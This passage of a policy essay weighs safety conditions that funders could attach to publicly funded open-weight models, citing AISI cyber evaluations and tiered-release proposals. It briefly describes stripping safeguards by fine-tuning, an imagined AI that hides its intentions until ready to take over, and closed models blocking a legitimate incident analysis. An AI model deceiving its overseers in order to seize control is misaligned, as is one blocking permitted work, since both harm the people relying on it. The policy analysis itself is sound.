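The signatories discuss the dangers of open weights more openly than Lambert did in the ATOM Project's manifesto. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban would be the wrong response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

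*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports an incident that supports the point about defenders. Investigators were examining more than 17,000 real events from a cyberattack when commercial closed models blocked the analysis. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own machines. It finished the job in hours, and no stolen credentials left the company.

The signatories are less convincing on timing. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", but they concede that nobody can take back published weights. If the government waits for a demonstrated harm, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers.

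*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a better defense of waiting. It argues that people should push for preemptive action only when the first warning would come too late. Criminal hacking with open models doesn't meet that condition, because society could see the first attacks and respond. The essay's example of a threat that does is a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. By the same reasoning, the case for waiting is weaker for biology than for hacking, because a company can sometimes repair a software flaw in days, but the first sign of an engineered virus might be an outbreak.

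The letter does not define a premature restriction. A ban on publishing capable models would clearly be one. A condition on a federal award is much milder, since it binds only developers that choose to take the money. A duty to test a model and report the results also does not stop anyone from publishing it. The signatories could accept such a duty without contradicting themselves. They ask for public investment in evaluation frameworks, which would make the tests cheaper.

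### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on July 27. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

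He agreed with much of the letter but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests to settle the question.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies' shared concern about powerful open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if open ones became harder to release. But Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and would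 benefit if they became easier to release, so the companies' motives do little to settle the argument.

The worry about capture is weaker for the developers that the government funds, because Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models from startups and universities. Anthropic's own proposed framework, as *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes it, covers a developer only if it:

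- trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and
- either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

Ai2 is far below both financial thresholds. Even the 10,000-GPU cluster that the ATOM Project wanted would cost about $263 million a year, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A nonprofit could therefore train a model well above the compute threshold and still have no obligations under Anthropic's plan.

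In an essay for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy goes further than Amodei and wants companies to be required to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* says the White House's reported decision to leave open models out of its voluntary review may be a sign that it wants more American open models. For now, a condition on a funding award is one of the few tools that could apply to a publicly funded model.

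### The case for more public investment

In September, the Open Forum for AI called for faster development of American open models. Carnegie Mellon University leads the forum, which brings together other universities, nonprofits, and individual fellows from industry and government. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, handles the forum's policy work.

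According to the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the forum wants more "focus, investment, and collaboration" from industry, universities and government. The main argument is economic: open models let organizations keep control of their own systems and lower their costs, which increases competition. The Open Source Initiative does not mention risk evaluation in its announcement, although the forum describes its general aims as responsible and ethical AI.

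The forum could contribute evidence on safety conditions. In May 2025, the Open Source Initiative (2025) encouraged the administration to consult its members' research on the economic effects of regulating openness. An agency deciding whether to require a safety test would want to know how much similar rules had cost developers elsewhere.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes a case for investment that depends on safety. Hedlin shares the usual worries about open models but thinks that if the United States abandoned open weights over those worries, the world would use Chinese models instead, some of which might be more dangerous.

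He gives two reasons why American leadership would help. First, the United States has many safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it is well placed to work out how to remove dangerous abilities from open models and add guardrails that are hard to strip out. It could then share those methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Second, if only China had frontier open models, an American proposal for common safety standards would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

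Hedlin's most ambitious proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed payment to any American laboratory whose open model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. He also suggests that agencies with suitable needs prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to train on the closed models' answers.

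Under NSF's award to Ai2, the government pays during the work and has less leverage as the project goes on. Hedlin's plan would solve this problem by paying on delivery, so a laboratory that failed the safety criteria would receive nothing. However, the government would have to test the model before the laboratory uploaded it, because refusing to pay for a dangerous model would not stop people from using it once it was online.

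Hedlin thinks the commitment should be worth tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be more than 260 times NSF's share of the Ai2 project.

Safer American models would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least safe model available. They would help ordinary users who would otherwise pick a less secure model, and would help much more if Chinese developers adopted the same methods. Hedlin's argument therefore depends on technical progress and cooperation with China, neither of which an American funder can guarantee.

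### The safe-harbour bargain

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published on October 23 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes relying on private companies to supply the models. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, who wrote the paper, argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, and therefore hard to plan around. The leading American companies keep even their older models private, in part because they fear distillation.

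Those companies also want something from Congress. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and they have asked for a safe harbour, a provision that would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade:

| | What it involves |
|---|---|
| The developer's duty | Publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule |
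| The condition on release | Each model must first pass an independent risk evaluation |
| The developer's protection | Legal room to cooperate with other laboratories on safety, and against theft and distillation |

Suppose two companies notice the same group creating thousands of accounts to copy their models. Under the safe harbour, they could compare records and block the accounts together without worrying that a court would call this collusion. In return, each would have to release open models regularly, but only after an outside evaluator had approved them.

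This is a true release condition and is stronger than anything in NSF's public terms for Ai2. It would also apply to companies whose models are far more capable than Ai2's. The Manhattan Institute expects regular American releases to compete with Chinese ones on price as well. It reasons that any company with servers can host an open model, and competition between hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

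Whether companies would accept the trade depends on how much they need the antitrust protection. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate cooperation on AI security. But Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. If Miller is right, a company could turn down the trade, keep its models private and still do much of the security work.

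The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. A safe harbour that required a pass would avoid the first problem, but an overworked evaluator facing a fixed release date might still be tempted to rush.

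The bargain would do little for Ai2, which already publishes everything and has few secrets to distill. If the bargain succeeded, it might weaken the case for funding Ai2, since scientists would have stronger open models from the leading companies. Those companies would probably not publish their training data, though, so some research would still need a fully open model.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that the evidence of a model's safety should determine how widely its developer shares it. They reject a simple choice between open and closed. Their report, *Beyond the Binary*, is dated July 2025 and was posted online in February 2026.

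A review of how developers decided what to publish found no common standard. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose high chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability, was free to download with few constraints. The index does not measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but the two companies treated models of similar ability differently. Meta had released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a way to filter users' requests but no plan for testing dangerous capabilities.

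OpenAI took more care with gpt-oss, its 2025 open model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and trained a version to perform malicious tasks. It published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. The paper calls this approach sensible but points out that no outsider oversaw it and that the models used for comparison keep changing.

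Their proposal has roughly four levels of access:

- **Open download** would remain suitable for most models.
- **Verified access** would let only credentialed researchers download a model that exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value. Some medical databases already work this way.
- **A sandbox** would let people experiment with a model without receiving its weights.
- **No release** would apply when no safe form of access existed.

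Özcan and colleagues do not set numerical thresholds for moving between levels. They want national AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and to publish the testing methods. Developers would prepare a plan for staged release. Public and philanthropic funders would pay for research on safeguards that survive modification, tools to test models before release, and research on which parts of an AI system add most to its risk. This last area of research is directly relevant to Ai2, because they warn that publishing training data alongside weights can make a model easier to repurpose.

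SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has published a similar plan to begin with monitored access and move toward open weights only as evidence supports it.

Supporters of full openness can object that verified access would be expensive, because a nonprofit would have to check applicants, and easy to defeat, because one careless or dishonest user could post the weights publicly. Restricting a model would also achieve little while an equally capable one was available elsewhere. Both objections are strong for today's Ai2 models but weaker for a model with unusual biological capabilities, because no substitute might exist and even a few months before a leak could give defenders time to prepare.

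### The capability gap and removable safeguards

Both sides cite the British AI Security Institute's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

The first part of the test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

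In the second part, each model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that, on average over ten attempts per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

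Supporters of safety conditions can point out that the gap has narrowed since 2025, which leaves less time to repair systems. Opponents can reply that the open models were still behind, and that an American model weaker than GLM-5.2 would add little risk.

The gap may also widen again. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. When AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

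None of these cyber results applies directly to biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months, and AISI's own tests found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Experts disagree about how urgent the biological risk is. Özcan and colleagues compare a 2025 National Academies report with a RAND paper. The report found that specialized biological design tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while the paper warned that language models were approaching expert level. The two studied different kinds of AI, and both concluded that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise.

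There is less disagreement that users can remove an open model's safeguards. Refusals hardly impeded AISI's tests, and thousands of modified models without guardrails are available on Hugging Face, according to Özcan and colleagues. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it, and standard tests often miss the change. That matters for a project like Ai2's, which encourages scientists to adapt its models.

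Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive such changes. Some try to make a model resist tampering, and others try to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but early-stage, so a funder cannot yet rely on a model's refusals.

### Four conditions a funder could attach

An agency could add conditions to its own awards without waiting for Congress to settle the wider dispute. The main objection would be that stricter terms would make American models worse or delay their release, leading researchers to use Chinese ones instead.

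Many people already use open Chinese models, which accounted for up to 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which signed the July letter. The Manhattan Institute attributes their success largely to price. A safety condition would therefore drive researchers away mainly if it changed a model's price, quality, licence or release date. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 is only months behind the leaders in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

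The table applies the objection to four possible conditions. The dollar figures are rough estimates for one major model, and the assumptions behind them follow.

| Condition | Cost to a nonprofit | Benefit for a model like Olmo 3 | Risk of losing researchers to Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk evaluation | About $125,000, mostly for staff | Small now, but useful as a baseline | Very low |
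| Notify the agency 30 days before release | A few days of work and up to a month's delay | Small unless someone can test the model | Low |
| Filter dangerous training data | About 1% more computing, plus some lost knowledge | Small, but larger for a biology model | Moderate in the affected fields |
| Pay for outside testing | Nothing if the funder pays, otherwise perhaps $500,000 | Small now, but more trustworthy than self-testing | Low if the tests have a deadline |

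The computing for a risk evaluation is cheap. AISI's short tasks used at most 875 million tokens per model (70 tasks, five attempts each, and 2.5 million tokens per attempt). Ten attempts at the simulated network could use another billion. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so all these tests would cost about $860.

Staff would cost much more. Two specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $125,000 for three months, less than 0.2% of NSF's $75 million. This assumes they could reuse existing tests, because building a realistic network or a good biology test takes far longer. They should also test a version that cooperates with harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

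For a model like Olmo 3, the evaluation would probably confirm that attackers could do as well with Qwen. It would be more useful later, when Ai2 trained a stronger model and could see which abilities had grown. Researchers would have little reason to leave Olmo, since they would receive the same weights under the same licence. The agency could also exempt small projects from the evaluation. In 2024 NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before release, and publish the results as far as possible. The agency could include such criteria in its awards, for example by requiring an evaluation only when a model is much larger than the developer's last one or has trained on specialized biological data.

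Notice to the agency would be even less of a burden, but an official who received it might not know what to do with it. NSF would need an arrangement with CAISI or another group that could examine the model within the 30 days. Requiring a separate notice for each of Ai2's many checkpoints would be unreasonable, but one notice before a training run's first public checkpoint would be manageable. A month's delay might lose a few researchers who were about to start a project, but most could use the previous version while they waited.

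Filtering is the most difficult of the four. A developer would run a smaller model over the training data to find and remove documents that could help someone make a weapon. With a one-billion-parameter filter and the six trillion tokens estimated for Olmo 3, the computing would be:

2 × (1 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1% of the computing used to train Olmo 3 32B. The more serious risk is to science, because a filter that removed too many virology papers would make the model less useful to people developing vaccines. They might well choose a Chinese model trained on those papers instead. This can happen quickly, as it did when the investigators switched to GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked their work.

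Filtering has one advantage over refusal training, which is that a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. But a user who has the missing documents can add that knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on them, which takes little computing. A fully open developer that published a complete list of what it had removed would also show attackers what to read. An agency could limit the damage by requiring a narrow filter for the most dangerous material and paying for a separate version that vetted biologists could use.

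Outside testing would address the complaint that the public has to take a developer's word. At an assumed $500,000 per test, testing five major models over the life of the Ai2 award would cost $2.5 million, about 3% of NSF's share. The $500,000 is not a market price, and a test that needed new laboratory experiments could cost more. NSF should add the money to the award, because otherwise Ai2 would have to take it from research. The government could set the standard and let others do the checking, as with the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

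The government could also use its own testers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, while there are only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluation could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Even fewer developers have large federal awards for open models, so testing their models too would not greatly increase CAISI's work.

An award would have to specify when the test takes place. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights, which was too late to affect the release. A funder could require the developer to hand over the finished model 60 days before uploading it, and allow publication if the evaluator had not reported by then. This rule would be reasonable for a model at Olmo 3's level, but for one trained on detailed virology data, the funder might want the right to extend the deadline if early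 results looked dangerous.
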